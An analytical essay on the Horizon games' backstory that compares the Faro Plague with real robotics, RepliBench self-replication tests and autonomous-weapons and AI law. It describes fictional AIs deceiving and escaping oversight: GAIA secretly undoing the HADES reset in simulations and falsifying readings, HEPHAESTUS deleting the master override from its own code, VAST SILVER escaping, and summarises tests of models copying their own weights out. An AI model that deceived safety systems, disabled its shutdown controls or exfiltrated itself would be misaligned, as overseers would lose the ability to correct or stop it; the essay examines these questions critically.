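In 2009, eight years before the game came out, the American military's research agency DARPA was funding a robot that would gather its own fuel. Robotic Technology Inc. in Maryland was developing the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, to run on twigs, grass and leaves. Cyclone Power Technologies in Florida was responsible for the engine.

According to Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet*, Cyclone had completed the first stage by July 2009. It had connected a compact furnace for plant matter to a steam generator and made enough steam to run a six-cylinder, 16-horsepower engine. The robot still had to find, recognise and pick up its food, and Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* said the hard part came next.

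Because battlefields also contain bodies, several outlets wrote about a flesh-eating robot. Cyclone Power Technologies (2009) responded that the machine was "strictly vegetarian". Popular Science's *Darpa's Self-Feeding Sentry Robot is Not a Man-Eater, Company Protests* (2009) quotes Cyclone's chief executive, Harry Schoell, as saying that feeding on people "is not our mission" and that the company wanted to make power from plants.

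There is no reason to doubt him, but a furnace can burn either a branch or a body, although wet flesh burns badly. The robot's software would have determined what it collected for fuel. Faro's rule that his robots should consume living things only in an emergency was the same kind of safeguard, only as reliable as the software.

If EATR's engine turned a tenth of its fuel's heat into motion, it would burn about 23 kilograms of dry plants an hour at full power. For the Faro Plague to burn all life in 15 months, it would need about 4.4 billion such engines running day and night, or around three for every car in the world today.

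### Copying in 2025 and 2026

Computer programs have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s. Researchers have more recently asked whether an AI model can do this on its own initiative. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-copying into parts: getting money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of its developer's systems, installing them on another computer and keeping the copy running.

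The best models of early 2025 could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves. They could rent computers from cloud companies and copy files out past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are best taken as a minimum for what current models can do.

An AI can copy itself in minutes, far faster than a Horus could build another Horus. But each copy needs a computer to run on, and people make the computers. An AI that copied itself perfectly would soon fill every machine it could break into or rent, and then its growth would stop.

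Hardware is much further behind. Since 2008, hobbyists have had a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts, but they have to buy its motors and electronics and assemble it by hand. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University demonstrated small robots that grow by attaching human-made modules to themselves. Factory robots help assemble other robots, but the parts come from hundreds of suppliers.

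Engineers call the missing ability *closure*, the ability of a machine to make every part it needs from materials it can find. Closure has to be complete or nearly so. If a Horus can make everything except its processors, the swarm stops growing when its processors run out, and the formula no longer applies. A factory for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars and depends on specialised equipment from several countries. Each Horus would have to carry the equivalent of such a factory and build another for each new Horus. The robots could salvage chips from the machines they captured, which might be enough for a large swarm but would not let it double indefinitely.

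### What would still be alive

Even a swarm with complete closure and unlimited metal would have trouble consuming the life in the sea. Oceans cover 71 per cent of the Earth but hold only about 1 per cent of its living matter, according to Bar-On and colleagues. Averaged over all depths, a tonne of seawater contains about 9 milligrams of dry living matter, with enough energy to lift that tonne less than two centimetres. Pushing the water through a filter fine enough to catch plankton takes far more energy than that. Robots could gain energy by hunting fish and dense patches of krill, but they would use more fuel collecting the rest than they got from it. Plankton also replaces itself within days.

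Life underground is safer still. About 15 per cent of all living matter is in the deep subsurface, which Bar-On and colleagues define as the sediment and rock beneath the sea floor and the ground more than eight metres down on land. Most of this life is bacteria and similar microbes, some of which take thousands of years to replace themselves. A robot would burn more fuel digging them out than it would get from them. Nearer the surface, the swarm could tear up roots, but it probably wouldn't find every bacterial spore in the soil.

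The game's claim that the planet ends up sterile is therefore the least plausible part of its premise. If such a disaster really happened, sea life and soil microbes would probably survive, which would make GAIA's work easier.

The swarm could wipe out humanity by consuming far less than all life. The world's crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly 2 per cent of all plant matter. The swarm shown in the game, with millions of small robots and thousands of Horuses, could burn all of that in about four months if it attacked the fields first, and stored food would not last the survivors long. If machines could copy themselves as the Chariot robots do, they could kill nearly everyone within Sobeck's 15 months, though killing all life would take far longer.

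## Whom does the story blame?

The Chariot robots could copy themselves, feed on living things and shut out their maker because Ted Faro wanted them to. In the game's documents, he is responsible for most of what goes wrong in the 21st century, and for a second crime after the extinction. But he didn't write the software, he needed customers, and the one law that might have applied to his robots tested for the wrong thing.

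### The record against Faro

At the ruins of Faro's headquarters, Aloy receives a biography of him written while he was still famous. According to this text, which Horizon Wiki's *Bio* reproduces, he studied business for two years, dropped out in 2033 and founded Faro Automated Solutions. The company struggled until it began selling robot servants and bodyguards. It became a giant in the 2040s, a decade the characters call the Claw-back, when its "green robots" led the effort to repair the climate. At the end of that decade it opened a military branch, and by 2053 it dominated the world market for automated weapons. Faro became the first trillionaire.

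The biography doesn't mention Elisabet Sobeck, whose work on the green robots had built the company's reputation. Faro hired her soon after she finished her doctorate at 20, and she became his chief scientist within two years. According to Horizon Wiki's *Elisabet Sobeck*, she resigned in 2048, disgusted by the company's move into weapons, and founded a rival environmental company, Miriam Technologies. Faro harassed her with lawsuits and dropped them only in October 2064, when he needed her help. He had therefore known for sixteen years that she thought he should not be making weapons.

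He also had no financial need to make them. His company was thriving, and the press already called him the man who saved the planet. Once he had entered the arms trade, according to BreezeWiki, the company habitually stirred up tension between rival customers so that both would buy more robots.

The sequel adds the history of the Greenhouse, the laboratory where Aloy sees the microscopic swarm at work. Its public task was to relieve a food crisis. According to Game Rant, Faro feared that competitors had overtaken him and switched the laboratory to developing harvesting robots, a project that later acquired a secret military purpose. Game Rant thinks the robots probably became the Scarabs, weapons in the Chariot line, although the game never confirms this.

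Faro conceived the Chariot line himself, talked his programmers into it and ordered them to leave out any back door. He had a reassuring phrase for each of its dangerous features. TV Tropes' *Characters / Horizon Zero Dawn Old World*, part of a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, lists several. He called the robots "peacekeepers", said they consumed living matter only "in emergencies", and described their copying as "limited self-manufacture", though nothing in the game explains the limit.

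On 1 November 2064, Sobeck gave Faro her findings on the rogue swarm and noticed that he cared most about keeping the news from the public. When he hesitated to approve Zero Dawn two days later, she threatened to tell the world that the disaster was his fault. He gave in and paid for the whole project with his own money.

The harm done by Faro's secrecy is hard to judge. The fault appeared in the last quarter of 2064, so he can't have hidden it for much more than a month before Sobeck briefed the American military leadership. But a swarm is easiest to destroy while it is small. Codes could not stop this one, and those weeks may have been the only time when bombs could have. Sobeck considered containment impossible by 1 November, but nobody in the game says whether it was already impossible at the beginning of October.

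### The deletion of APOLLO

Faro survived the extinction in Thebes, a private bunker. From there he kept pestering the Alphas, the project's leading scientists, for technical updates he seemed unable to follow. Sobeck dealt with him so the others could work. After her death, nobody at GAIA Prime could manage him.

Faro had also obtained a secret back door into the system that was supposed to bring back life. According to BreezeWiki, he forced Hank Shaw, a member of the project, to install it, and it gave him more authority than the Alphas had. He had earlier refused to allow a back door in his weapons, even for his own company.

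TV Tropes' *Quotes / Horizon Zero Dawn* has a transcript of Faro's confrontation with the Alphas. They are in the control room when one of them, Charles Ronson, finds that something called Omega clearance has locked him out. Faro appears as a hologram. He stumbles over his words, apologises for alarming them and loses his temper when they keep trying to get back in. He tells them he can't stop thinking about the blameless people who will come after. The Alphas want to give those people knowledge as if it were a gift, but he calls it "our disease" and the new humans the cure.

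Samina Ebadji, who leads APOLLO, reminds Faro that they have discussed this before and that APOLLO has more than three thousand failsafe conditions. Faro replies that he purged it and every copy three minutes ago. Ronson calls this "cultural obliteration". Faro says he is sorry, but sometimes "to protect innocents... innocents have to die". The air starts to leave the room. He kills the Alphas so that they can't rebuild what he has deleted.

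Many players don't believe Faro's reason. According to another TV Tropes page, he wiped out the archive so that future generations would never learn who ended the world. His wording in the transcript gives this some support, since he talks about "our" disease, which spreads the blame over the whole species, and never mentions his robots.

*Forbidden West* makes Faro look worse. In Thebes he has a doctor alter his genes to stop him ageing, and he expects the new humans to find him there and accept his guidance. That plan makes it unlikely that he deleted the archive only to protect them from the old world's influence, as he told the Alphas. Still, he was deteriorating mentally and may have believed that explanation when he gave it. Guilt and vanity both gave him a motive, and he may not have known which was driving him.

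Faro's argument has some merit, since the people who built the swarm had all the knowledge in APOLLO and still built it. But by deleting APOLLO, he erased the warning about the machines that were still buried. Centuries later, the Eclipse cult dug up Scarabs and Khopeshes without knowing that such machines had once destroyed life on Earth, the kind of mistake a history lesson can prevent.

The new humans were cruel even without the knowledge in the APOLLO archive. Jiran, a king of the Carja tribe, sent his armies to seize people from neighbouring tribes for ritual sacrifice. Sylens remarks bitterly that Faro never had to watch the slaughter in the Sun-Ring, the Carja arena. APOLLO might not have prevented the killings, since educated societies have committed atrocities too, but they refute Faro's idea that cruelty came from the archive.

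Other harms follow more directly. An inventor of the Oseram tribe has to reinvent the phonograph. HADES can pass itself off as a Carja god because nobody knows what an AI is. It can also get Sylens's help in exchange for lessons in subjects such as physics and calculus, which APOLLO would have taught him as a child. The purge also destroyed nearly every backup of GAIA, so when GAIA blows itself up in 3020, almost nothing is left to restore it from.

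One copy of APOLLO survived because Faro could erase only the copies on Earth. Before the extinction, Sobeck's team had made a deal with Far Zenith, the group behind the starship *Odyssey*. According to Horizon Wiki's *Zero Dawn Trade Agreement*, Far Zenith supplied 500 artificial wombs, research and an early archive in exchange for a preliminary version of APOLLO. Aloy's side recovers that copy in the sequel, about a thousand years later.

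### The engineers, the buyer and the generals

Faro could not have built the robots alone. Brad Andac, an engineer at his company, wrote the routines that let the Chariot robots copy themselves. He later joined Zero Dawn to atone. Another character who followed him for a while found that he drank until he blacked out every night. Andac recalls how good Faro was at charming people into building killer robots and suppressing their consciences.

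Some staff did leave, including Sobeck and Margo Shen, who became one of the Alphas. Blizzard Watch's *A look back at Horizon Zero Dawn and Ted Faro* (2022) argues that by the time Faro proposed the Chariot line, nobody brave enough to refuse him remained. The programmers evidently remembered his order about the back door better than he did, but they had shipped the software anyway. The company also had fewer people to object than one might expect. An advertisement reproduced on Villains Wiki cites "over 25,000 human employees", a small number for the largest corporation in history. Robots presumably did the rest of the work.

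Hartz-Timor gets little attention in the game. It acted responsibly in trying its shutdown codes, so its share of the blame is for buying a self-replicating army as an energy company. As far as the documents show, no government objected to the purchase.

Governments were customers themselves. General Herres of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had championed the kind of automated forces the swarm could capture. He then authorised Operation: Enduring Victory and the lie about a superweapon. Secrecy required other crimes. Soldiers abducted the experts Sobeck wanted, and anyone who refused to join had to choose between permanent detention and medical euthanasia. When the other chiefs objected to the plan, Herres overruled them.

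Herres didn't excuse himself. In his last message he called the extinction of life his "only lasting achievement" and said he had merely delayed it "by throwing more death at it". He turned down a place in Elysium, the bunker for the project's staff, and sent Sobeck a full account of his actions so that posterity could judge him. She answered that without those actions there would be no posterity. The account was meant for APOLLO, so Faro's purge presumably destroyed it too.

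Sobeck's answer is a good defence of the fighting. The last defensive line, at Wichita in Kansas, collapsed when GAIA was running but not quite finished, and if it had fallen much earlier, the Earth would have stayed dead. Her answer is a weaker defence of the lie, because people might have fought for their successors if someone had told them the truth. Lillian Barnett, a soldier, did something close to this. She began to doubt the official story and recorded tapes to broadcast, but after Sobeck met her and told her everything, she cancelled the broadcast to protect the project.

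But one person's agreement, after a private conversation with Sobeck, is weak evidence of what billions would have done, and mass desertion would have ended the only plan. Sobeck shares responsibility for this choice with Herres, though the game treats her more leniently, perhaps because she is the heroine's model and he is a military officer.

### The Turing Act and VAST SILVER

The old world had a law on artificial intelligence. In the 2030s, engineers built an AI called VAST SILVER to regulate the climate, and at some point it "escaped". In response, American lawmakers hurriedly drafted the Turing Act in 2044. It capped machine sentience at a "Turing score" of 0.6 and created a regulator, the MIE, to test AIs and oversee their development and sale.

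Both the law and the escape come from documents in the games, not fans' guesswork. Horizon Wiki's *Turing Act* quotes a news item about a day of protest in June 2060, whose organisers called the act "the effective rebirth of state-sponsored slavery". The scores come from a test report by the regulator and an entry in Sobeck's journal. In another news item, which Horizon Wiki summarises, a campaign group sues for records of VAST SILVER's capture and alleged termination. The group's lawyer argues that executing a sentient being without trial would be a crime against humanity. None of these documents explains how VAST SILVER escaped or what it did afterwards.

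Another document contains a second-hand report of VAST SILVER loose on the internet in March 2064, about seven months before Faro lost control of the swarm. Skyline's *VAST SILVER*, a fan guide, suggests that the AI may have helped cause the glitch, but labels this as conjecture. The dates are the only evidence for it. If it were true, much of the blame would shift from a careless manufacturer to a hostile machine, though Faro would still have sold a weapon that could end the world after a single intrusion.

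The Turing Act failed to stop the swarm because it regulated how intelligent machines were rather than how dangerous they were. A Scarab needs no feelings to burn a forest, and a Horus that scored 0.1 could build new robots as well as one that scored 0.9. As far as the documents describe the act, it set no limits on copying, fuel or encryption and didn't require a reliable way to stop a machine.

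The act also worked poorly as a limit on sentience. CYAN, the AI that helped prevent the Yellowstone volcano from erupting, needed more emotional range than the legal limit of 0.6 allowed. She scored 0.61 and then 0.54, and the regulator accepted the higher score as an error. Her makers appear to have faked the lower one. Sobeck planned to launch GAIA at the limit, then raise it to 1.0 and beyond, and expected it to break the record of 1.38. Strict enforcement would have stopped both AIs, which protected life, but left the Chariot line on sale.

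### One man or the market?

Blizzard Watch calls Faro the game's real villain, ahead of HADES and the robots, and describes his motives as mundane and venal. Horizon's writers seem to agree. In Kotaku's *Horizon Forbidden West Dev Dishes On The Game’s Biggest Twist*, narrative director Ben McCaw discusses the scene where Aloy's party discovers that Faro is still alive in Thebes, hideously changed by his treatments. The player never sees him, but McCaw imagines a huge cancerous growth behind the door and calls Faro "sort of a cancer on humanity".

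Ted Faro is satisfying to hate, and fans run an online forum for hating him, but he makes the disaster look like a problem of character. If the world ended because he was a narcissist, the lesson is that trillionaires should be better people, and nobody has to ask why an energy company could buy a self-copying army or why the regulator was focused on measuring feelings.

An ordinary, fairly decent executive in Faro's place would probably have gone into weapons too, since competitors were already selling war robots. He would have wanted robots that no enemy could hack, and his customers would still have liked machines that repaired themselves and kept going when their fuel ran out. He might well have kept quiet about a fault for a few weeks while his engineers looked into it. He might have insisted on an independent stop command, which could have saved everyone, but no rule required one and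 a rival without one might have won the contract. Unlike Faro, though, he would not have murdered nine scientists to destroy a library.

The objection to blaming the market is that people in it behaved differently. Sobeck left and built a successful company without making weapons. Faro was rich enough to do the same, and he worked to increase the demand that supposedly forced him to make them. A lorry driver who speeds is at fault even if his employer sets impossible schedules. Andac and Herres could both have pointed to superiors, customers or enemies, but neither uses them as an excuse.

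The story is right about who is guilty, but it doesn't show that better people would have been enough to prevent the disaster. Faro lost his best engineer when Sobeck resigned, yet five years later he dominated the world market. Any safeguard that depends on having the right person in charge fails when that person leaves, as happened at Faro's company in 2048 and at GAIA Prime when Sobeck died. Arms buyers and weak law explain the swarm better than Faro's personality does.

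The deletion of APOLLO is much more Faro's own doing, but he still needed an opportunity. The project depended on his money, and its leaders relied on Sobeck to keep him calm instead of making sure he had no access. The sequel, *Forbidden West*, extends the blame from one rich man to a class of them, as Far Zenith's passengers come back to take the Earth from its inhabitants. A critic at Digital Trends reads the game as a sign of distrust in billionaires such as Jeff Bezos as leaders of space colonisation.

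### Which of Faro's decisions would today's rules reach?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should break off or ask an operator. People must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials review many such weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive the review in an urgent case.

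A Chariot swarm that fights and builds indefinitely should fail such a review. A careless official might accept its shutdown codes because they worked until the glitch, but a careful one would ask whether they still worked after the main software had failed. However, the directive binds only the American military, and the swarm that ended the world belonged to a corporation. Export licences might have stopped that sale if it crossed a border.

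Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Its current mandate ends at the end of 2026, and no treaty is yet in force. Its 2023 report calls for limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration, area and scale of its operation, limits that the Chariot line lacked.

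Rules for AI developers are newer. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models against intruders and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. Neither law requires regular outside audits like those that listed companies undergo for their accounts.

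| Faro's decision | US directive | UN limits, if they became a treaty | Duties on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To build weapons that copy themselves without limit | Yes, if the US military is the buyer | Probably, in countries that join | Hardly; the EU act exempts military systems |
| To leave out an independent way to stop them | Yes, with the same condition and a careful reviewer | Probably, through limits on duration | Hardly, for the same reason |
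| To sell a swarm to Hartz-Timor | No | Only if member states applied the limits to companies | No |
| To stir up tension between customers | No | No | No |
| To hide the fault in 2064 | Not for a private owner's swarm | No | Yes, if the software fell under the law |
| To take secret control of GAIA and delete APOLLO | No | No | Possibly, through security requirements |

The condition about the software could matter a great deal, because both laws identify the most powerful models largely by the amount of computation used to train them, 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Computation is easier to measure than sentience and is a better guide to what a system can do. But like the Turing score, it is a single number used as a proxy for danger, and a modest program in charge of a self-copying factory could fall well below both thresholds.

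The duties on developers come closest to addressing the crime for which Faro was most personally responsible. An outside auditor who listed everyone with the power to overrule the Alphas might have found the Omega clearance before Faro used it. But Zero Dawn was a secret emergency project, and only the people in the control room could have checked its access list.

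## How is GAIA built, and what keeps it in check?

Elisabet Sobeck put one machine, GAIA, in charge of bringing back life, knowing that nobody would be alive to supervise it. GAIA has feelings and makes its own judgements, but its nine subordinate functions only carry out narrow tasks. Until the signal of 3020 they had no minds of their own, and Horizon Wiki describes each as essentially a part of GAIA.

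Sobeck built GAIA, and each Alpha led a team that built one of its nine functions. In the sequel, GAIA sends Aloy a list of these functions, which Horizon Wiki's *The Subordinate Functions* reproduces. The list gives each function a share of "heuristic processing density", which seems to measure how much of the system's thinking that function does.

| Function | Task | Share of processing | Status at the end of *Forbidden West* |
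|---|---|---|---|
| AETHER | Clean the air and control the weather | 6.8% | Part of GAIA again |
| APOLLO | Teach the new humans | 4.8% | Part of GAIA again, with Far Zenith's copy of the archive |
| ARTEMIS | Bring back animals | 7.4% | Part of GAIA again |
| DEMETER | Repair the soil and bring back plants | 8.3% | Part of GAIA again |
| ELEUTHIA | Grow people from embryos and raise them | 3.6% | Part of GAIA again |
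| HADES | Wipe out a failed biosphere | 3.2% | Gone for good |
| HEPHAESTUS | Design, build and maintain the machines | 39.4% | At large in its network of factories |
| MINERVA | Break and broadcast the swarm's shutdown codes, hide GAIA | 17.2% | Part of GAIA again |
| POSEIDON | Clean the seas and rivers | 7.7% | Part of GAIA again |

This design is attractive because Sobeck had to get only one mind right. POSEIDON can't decide that the oceans matter more than the forests, because it has no opinion about either. The drawback is that nothing else in the system can balance the nine tasks against each other if GAIA is gone.

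GAIA also needs its subordinate functions. A backup of GAIA contains only a root kernel, which can grow into a full mind only when combined with them. In *Forbidden West*, Aloy has to recover three of them before GAIA can absorb HEPHAESTUS, because otherwise HEPHAESTUS would absorb GAIA. MINERVA, AETHER, DEMETER and POSEIDON together make 40.0 per cent, just above HEPHAESTUS's 39.4, and GAIA would fall well short without any one of them, which Guerrilla evidently intended. The margin may no longer exist by then, though. Horizon Wiki's *About HEPHAESTUS* reproduces notes in which Beta, a second clone of Sobeck, observes that HEPHAESTUS's code has grown.

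### From a dead planet to people

After MINERVA broke the swarm's codes, HEPHAESTUS built the towers that transmitted them. According to Game Rant, HEPHAESTUS made its more complex machines in underground factories called Cauldrons, with help from GAIA, AETHER and POSEIDON on the designs. These machines cleaned the air and the water. DEMETER then restored plants, ARTEMIS restored animals, and ELEUTHIA grew the first people.

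Some species never came back because the project had failed to collect their cells. TV Tropes' *Characters / Horizon Zero Dawn* describes one of the last attempts to collect samples. Charles Ronson, who led ARTEMIS, had promised to be at the deathbed of the man he loved, but stayed away to save samples of birds of paradise, which were also lost. Large animals needed human keepers, whom APOLLO would have trained, so the new world also lost some of its wildlife when Faro deleted that archive.

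GAIA failed three times, and HADES cleared away the results in 2154, 2161 and 2168. If these dates are correct, the swarm stopped before 2154, because GAIA couldn't have grown a biosphere while the robots were still there to eat it. That fits the estimate of about 2116 and rules out the 23rd century. The Horizon Wiki article that gives the dates also describes MINERVA as working on the shutdown for "hundreds of years", which can't be right if the dates are.

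Seven years is too short to grow a forest, so the second and third attempts probably failed early, while GAIA was still working on the air, the water or the first plants. The fourth took much longer, at least 130 years if life returned in the 24th century. HADES later calls the living world version five, which makes sense if the original biosphere was version one and the three failed attempts were versions two to four.

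### Why Sobeck wanted GAIA to care

GAIA developed emotions while Sobeck was still working on it, and the recordings suggest this delighted her. According to Horizon Wiki, she thought GAIA would do its job far better if it was truly sad about the extinction and felt like a guardian of whatever came next.

In a recorded conversation transcribed on TV Tropes, Sobeck tells GAIA about a childhood accident. She had wired an electronics kit to a car battery and solar panels, and it set fire to the grass and then to a pine perhaps a hundred years old. When her mother showed her the dead baby birds from its nests, Sobeck yelled that she didn't care. Her mother took her face in her hands and told her that she had to care, because "being smart will count for nothing if you don't make the world better".

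GAIA asks what Sobeck felt and what her mother said. It then notes that Sobeck often tells stories about her mother but has no child, and asks what she would have wished for her child. Sobeck says she would have wanted a daughter who was curious and unstoppable, with enough compassion to heal the world a little. Nearly a thousand years later, GAIA has a Cradle grow Aloy, who turns out much like the daughter Sobeck described.

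There was a practical case for building a machine that cares. As Blizzard Watch points out, GAIA had to work without human intervention because there would be no humans. Engineers can write instructions only for situations they foresee, and over centuries others are bound to arise. Normally a machine can then stop and ask, but GAIA couldn't. If it had only instructions, it would have had to follow whichever one came closest. A system that cares about what the instructions are for has a chance of working out what its makers would have wanted.

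Sobeck's team had not planned for uneducated people who hunted GAIA's machines for parts. GAIA responded by making the machines shy. It could have armed them, as HEPHAESTUS later did, or let the hunters cripple the restoration. GAIA still lost some machines, but the hunters could live off them and the restoration continued.

Aloy's birth is a harder case. Patrick Brochard-Klein, who led ELEUTHIA, had helped write two international accords on cloning and genetic experiments, and he promised to enforce them on the project even with humanity's future at stake. GAIA created Aloy as a clone of the project's dead leader because the leader's genes open doors, which is something such rules tend to forbid. Most people would forgive the decision because it saved the world, but it means that the rules held only as long as GAIA agreed with them.

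The main objection is that nobody can check whether a machine cares. Sobeck had little more than a year, and much of her evidence was GAIA's conversation. GAIA's curious, tender questions about her childhood could have come from a machine that cared or from one that had merely learned that Sobeck liked such questions.

Feelings can also change. After Sobeck's death, GAIA asked Brochard-Klein whether it should quarantine the processing cycles it was using to deal with her loss. He told it not to, because grief was natural. This was odd advice about a machine that was about to run a planet and had never been tested while grieving. GAIA did notice the change, report it and offer to undo it, as an operator would want, but it soon had no operators left to report to.

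### Geoffrey Hinton's mothers and babies

Eight years after the game came out, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI, proposed something close to Sobeck's design. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported that he suggested at a conference that August that developers give AI "maternal instincts".

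Hinton expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than people, and to want to survive and gain control. According to Fortune (2025), he concludes that people can't count on staying in charge. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He repeated the proposal in a December interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025).

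Hinton also addresses the worry that an AI's feelings might change. TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* quotes him as saying that most caring AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a good argument, since a parent who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop. But it covers only changes that the machine chooses, and the instinct could also fail through a fault or outside tampering. Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear, so nobody yet knows how to give a machine the instinct.

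Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems whose architecture lets them act only towards set goals and within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. An engineer can test the knife rule, but LeCun would find empathy as hard to specify as Hinton would.

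The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on hormones, physiology and brain mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie calls this the best critique and adds that a machine can at most simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once incentives change. The second point is stronger, because a machine that reliably behaved as if it cared would be safe enough without hormones, but someone would have to show that it was reliable. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, was also sceptical and preferred to talk about AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

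Li's concern fits GAIA well. A baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and when it goes to bed. Hinton calls the baby's influence control, though it is closer to being looked after. GAIA looks after humanity for centuries and decides how a planet full of machines will treat people who have no say and don't know that anyone is deciding. They are lucky that GAIA cares for them, but Sobeck's team did not want to rely on luck alone and gave GAIA some checks.

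### HADES, the planned reset

Sobeck doubted that GAIA would succeed at the first attempt. A half-working biosphere can be worse than none if it uses up seeds and embryos while it dies, and the team expected GAIA to keep trying to save one that could not recover. They therefore included HADES, which would take over the system, reverse GAIA's work and then return control to GAIA.

Sobeck assigned Travis Tate, a criminal hacker whom the project had recruited by force, to build HADES. According to BreezeWiki's *HADES*, Tate let HADES practise by hacking copies of GAIA at LATOPOLIS, a facility that no signal could enter or leave.

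Horizon Wiki's *HADES Protocol* reproduces Tate's note on the problem. If HADES took control too forcefully, it damaged GAIA, which then couldn't resume work. If it was too gentle, GAIA only pretended to give way, and in simulation after simulation it quietly undid what HADES was doing and falsified the readings to hide it. Tate writes that there "ain't nothing GAIA wouldn't do to keep life going", even when the life was simulated plants. He solved this by enclosing GAIA in a protective shell of code, intact but cut off from the controls, while HADES did its work.

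These tests are better evidence that GAIA cared than anything it said to Sobeck, because it acted on its concern even when that meant defying the plan. They also show that it would deceive its makers' safety system. Sobeck wanted a guardian who would never give up on life, and GAIA learned this so thoroughly that it would not accept an order to start again. In AI safety terms, GAIA had good values but poor corrigibility, at least when a living thing was at stake. Hinton's proposal has the same difficulty, since a devoted mother would be reluctant to agree that her child is beyond saving.

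It is less clear what could trigger HADES. No people would be around, and if GAIA made the final decision, Tate would not have needed a takeover. That leaves an automatic test of whether the biosphere could sustain life, although the accounts of HADES don't describe one. The reset worked as Tate intended all three times.

The system's weakness is that nothing in it could overrule HADES if it acted at the wrong time. In 3020 HADES tried to reverse a successful restoration, and GAIA couldn't hold it off. HADES had the smallest share of processing of all nine functions, but Tate had trained it to beat GAIA, which was the only skill it needed. It had nothing to do after 2168, yet it kept its full powers for another 852 years. A simple precaution would have been for the system to delete HADES once the new biosphere had been stable for a century or two.

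### The master override

The master override is a device that can purge GAIA or any of its functions. It is a safeguard in case the whole system, including GAIA, goes wrong.

According to Horizon Wiki's *Master Override*, which cites a recording of 5 June 2065 and Sobeck's journal for 16 July, Ted Faro pushed for a kill switch for GAIA. The idea was a good one, but Sobeck refused because she thought the man who had ended the world had no business giving advice on safe machines. She gave in after GAIA took Faro's side, which probably decided the matter. One press summary has GAIA itself asking for the override, but the wiki attributes the idea to Faro.

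GAIA argued for an override that could destroy it, which is reassuring but seems inconsistent with its deceiving HADES in the simulations to save some plants. GAIA may have cared more about life than about its own survival, which would explain both. An override protects life if GAIA ever becomes a danger to it, whereas a reset kills everything GAIA is trying to save.

The override's worst flaw is that no living person could use it during the roughly 950 years that GAIA ran the Earth. According to BreezeWiki, only Sobeck had the authority, which the device checked through her genes, but on the day GAIA Prime went into operation she went outside to close the faulty seal and never came back. References to "Alpha Clearance" in the sequel suggest that the other Alphas might have been able to use it too, but Faro murdered them. The device was also in GAIA Prime's control room, so anyone who wanted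 to stop GAIA had to get into its headquarters first.

GAIA repaired this by ordering the birth of someone with the right genes, but the plan nearly failed. In its last message, GAIA discovers that the registry of Alphas is corrupted, so the doors won't recognise Aloy. TV Tropes quotes its reaction: "Then I have failed... and life will end." GAIA then decides that Sobeck, as it calls the unborn Aloy, will find a way. Aloy succeeds after finding an intact registry in another ruin.

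The override's record in Aloy's hands is mixed:

- **HADES, at the Spire.** Aloy believes that she has purged it, but Sylens built the lance that carries the override and rigged it to send HADES to him.
- **HADES, in the sequel.** The purge works, on an enemy that months of interrogation have left crippled.
- **AETHER, POSEIDON and DEMETER.** The override returns them to their original code so that GAIA can take them back. None of them resists.
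- **HEPHAESTUS.** It has removed the override from its own code.

Nobody ever uses the override on GAIA, although that was the reason for building it.

Beta anticipates the problem with HEPHAESTUS in her notes on its growing code. She realises that it must be able to rewrite parts of itself and wonders whether it has changed its access protocols, which she doesn't "even want to think about". HEPHAESTUS had changed them. The override worked only because the functions' software was written to accept its commands, so a function that could edit its own software could disable the override. The Chariot robots had a similar flaw, since their shutdown codes depended on the program that had failed. Cutting the power to a Cauldron would not have required HEPHAESTUS's cooperation, but HEPHAESTUS had spread through a worldwide network of Cauldrons and could flee from one to another.

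Aloy's group found a way around this in Faro's bunker. HEPHAESTUS had removed Alpha Clearance, so the only access left was Faro's secret Omega clearance, the same backdoor that had wrecked the education of the new humans. GAIA estimated that merging with HEPHAESTUS would take 35 hours, or four and a half if Aloy and Beta worked together. They trapped HEPHAESTUS in a Cauldron and began the merge, but Far Zenith's people broke in before they could finish. HEPHAESTUS later escaped and has since tightened its security.

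### GAIA's distance from people

For centuries GAIA has no direct contact with the humans it restored. They never learn that it exists, and it knows little about them. When GAIA sends Aloy into the world, it has only basic information about the Nora, from which it infers that they will probably look after her.

GAIA's silence toward people in the first game looks more like a result of the original plan, in which APOLLO would have done the teaching, than like a deliberate safeguard. Horizon Wiki mentions no rule that forbids GAIA to speak to people, and the sequel suggests there is none. The second GAIA, which grows from a backup of the same kernel, talks freely with Aloy's friends and trains them to use their Focuses. Such a safeguard could still be sensible, because an AI that talks to people can persuade them, rule them or become their god. HADES later gains this kind of power easily in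 a world without schools.

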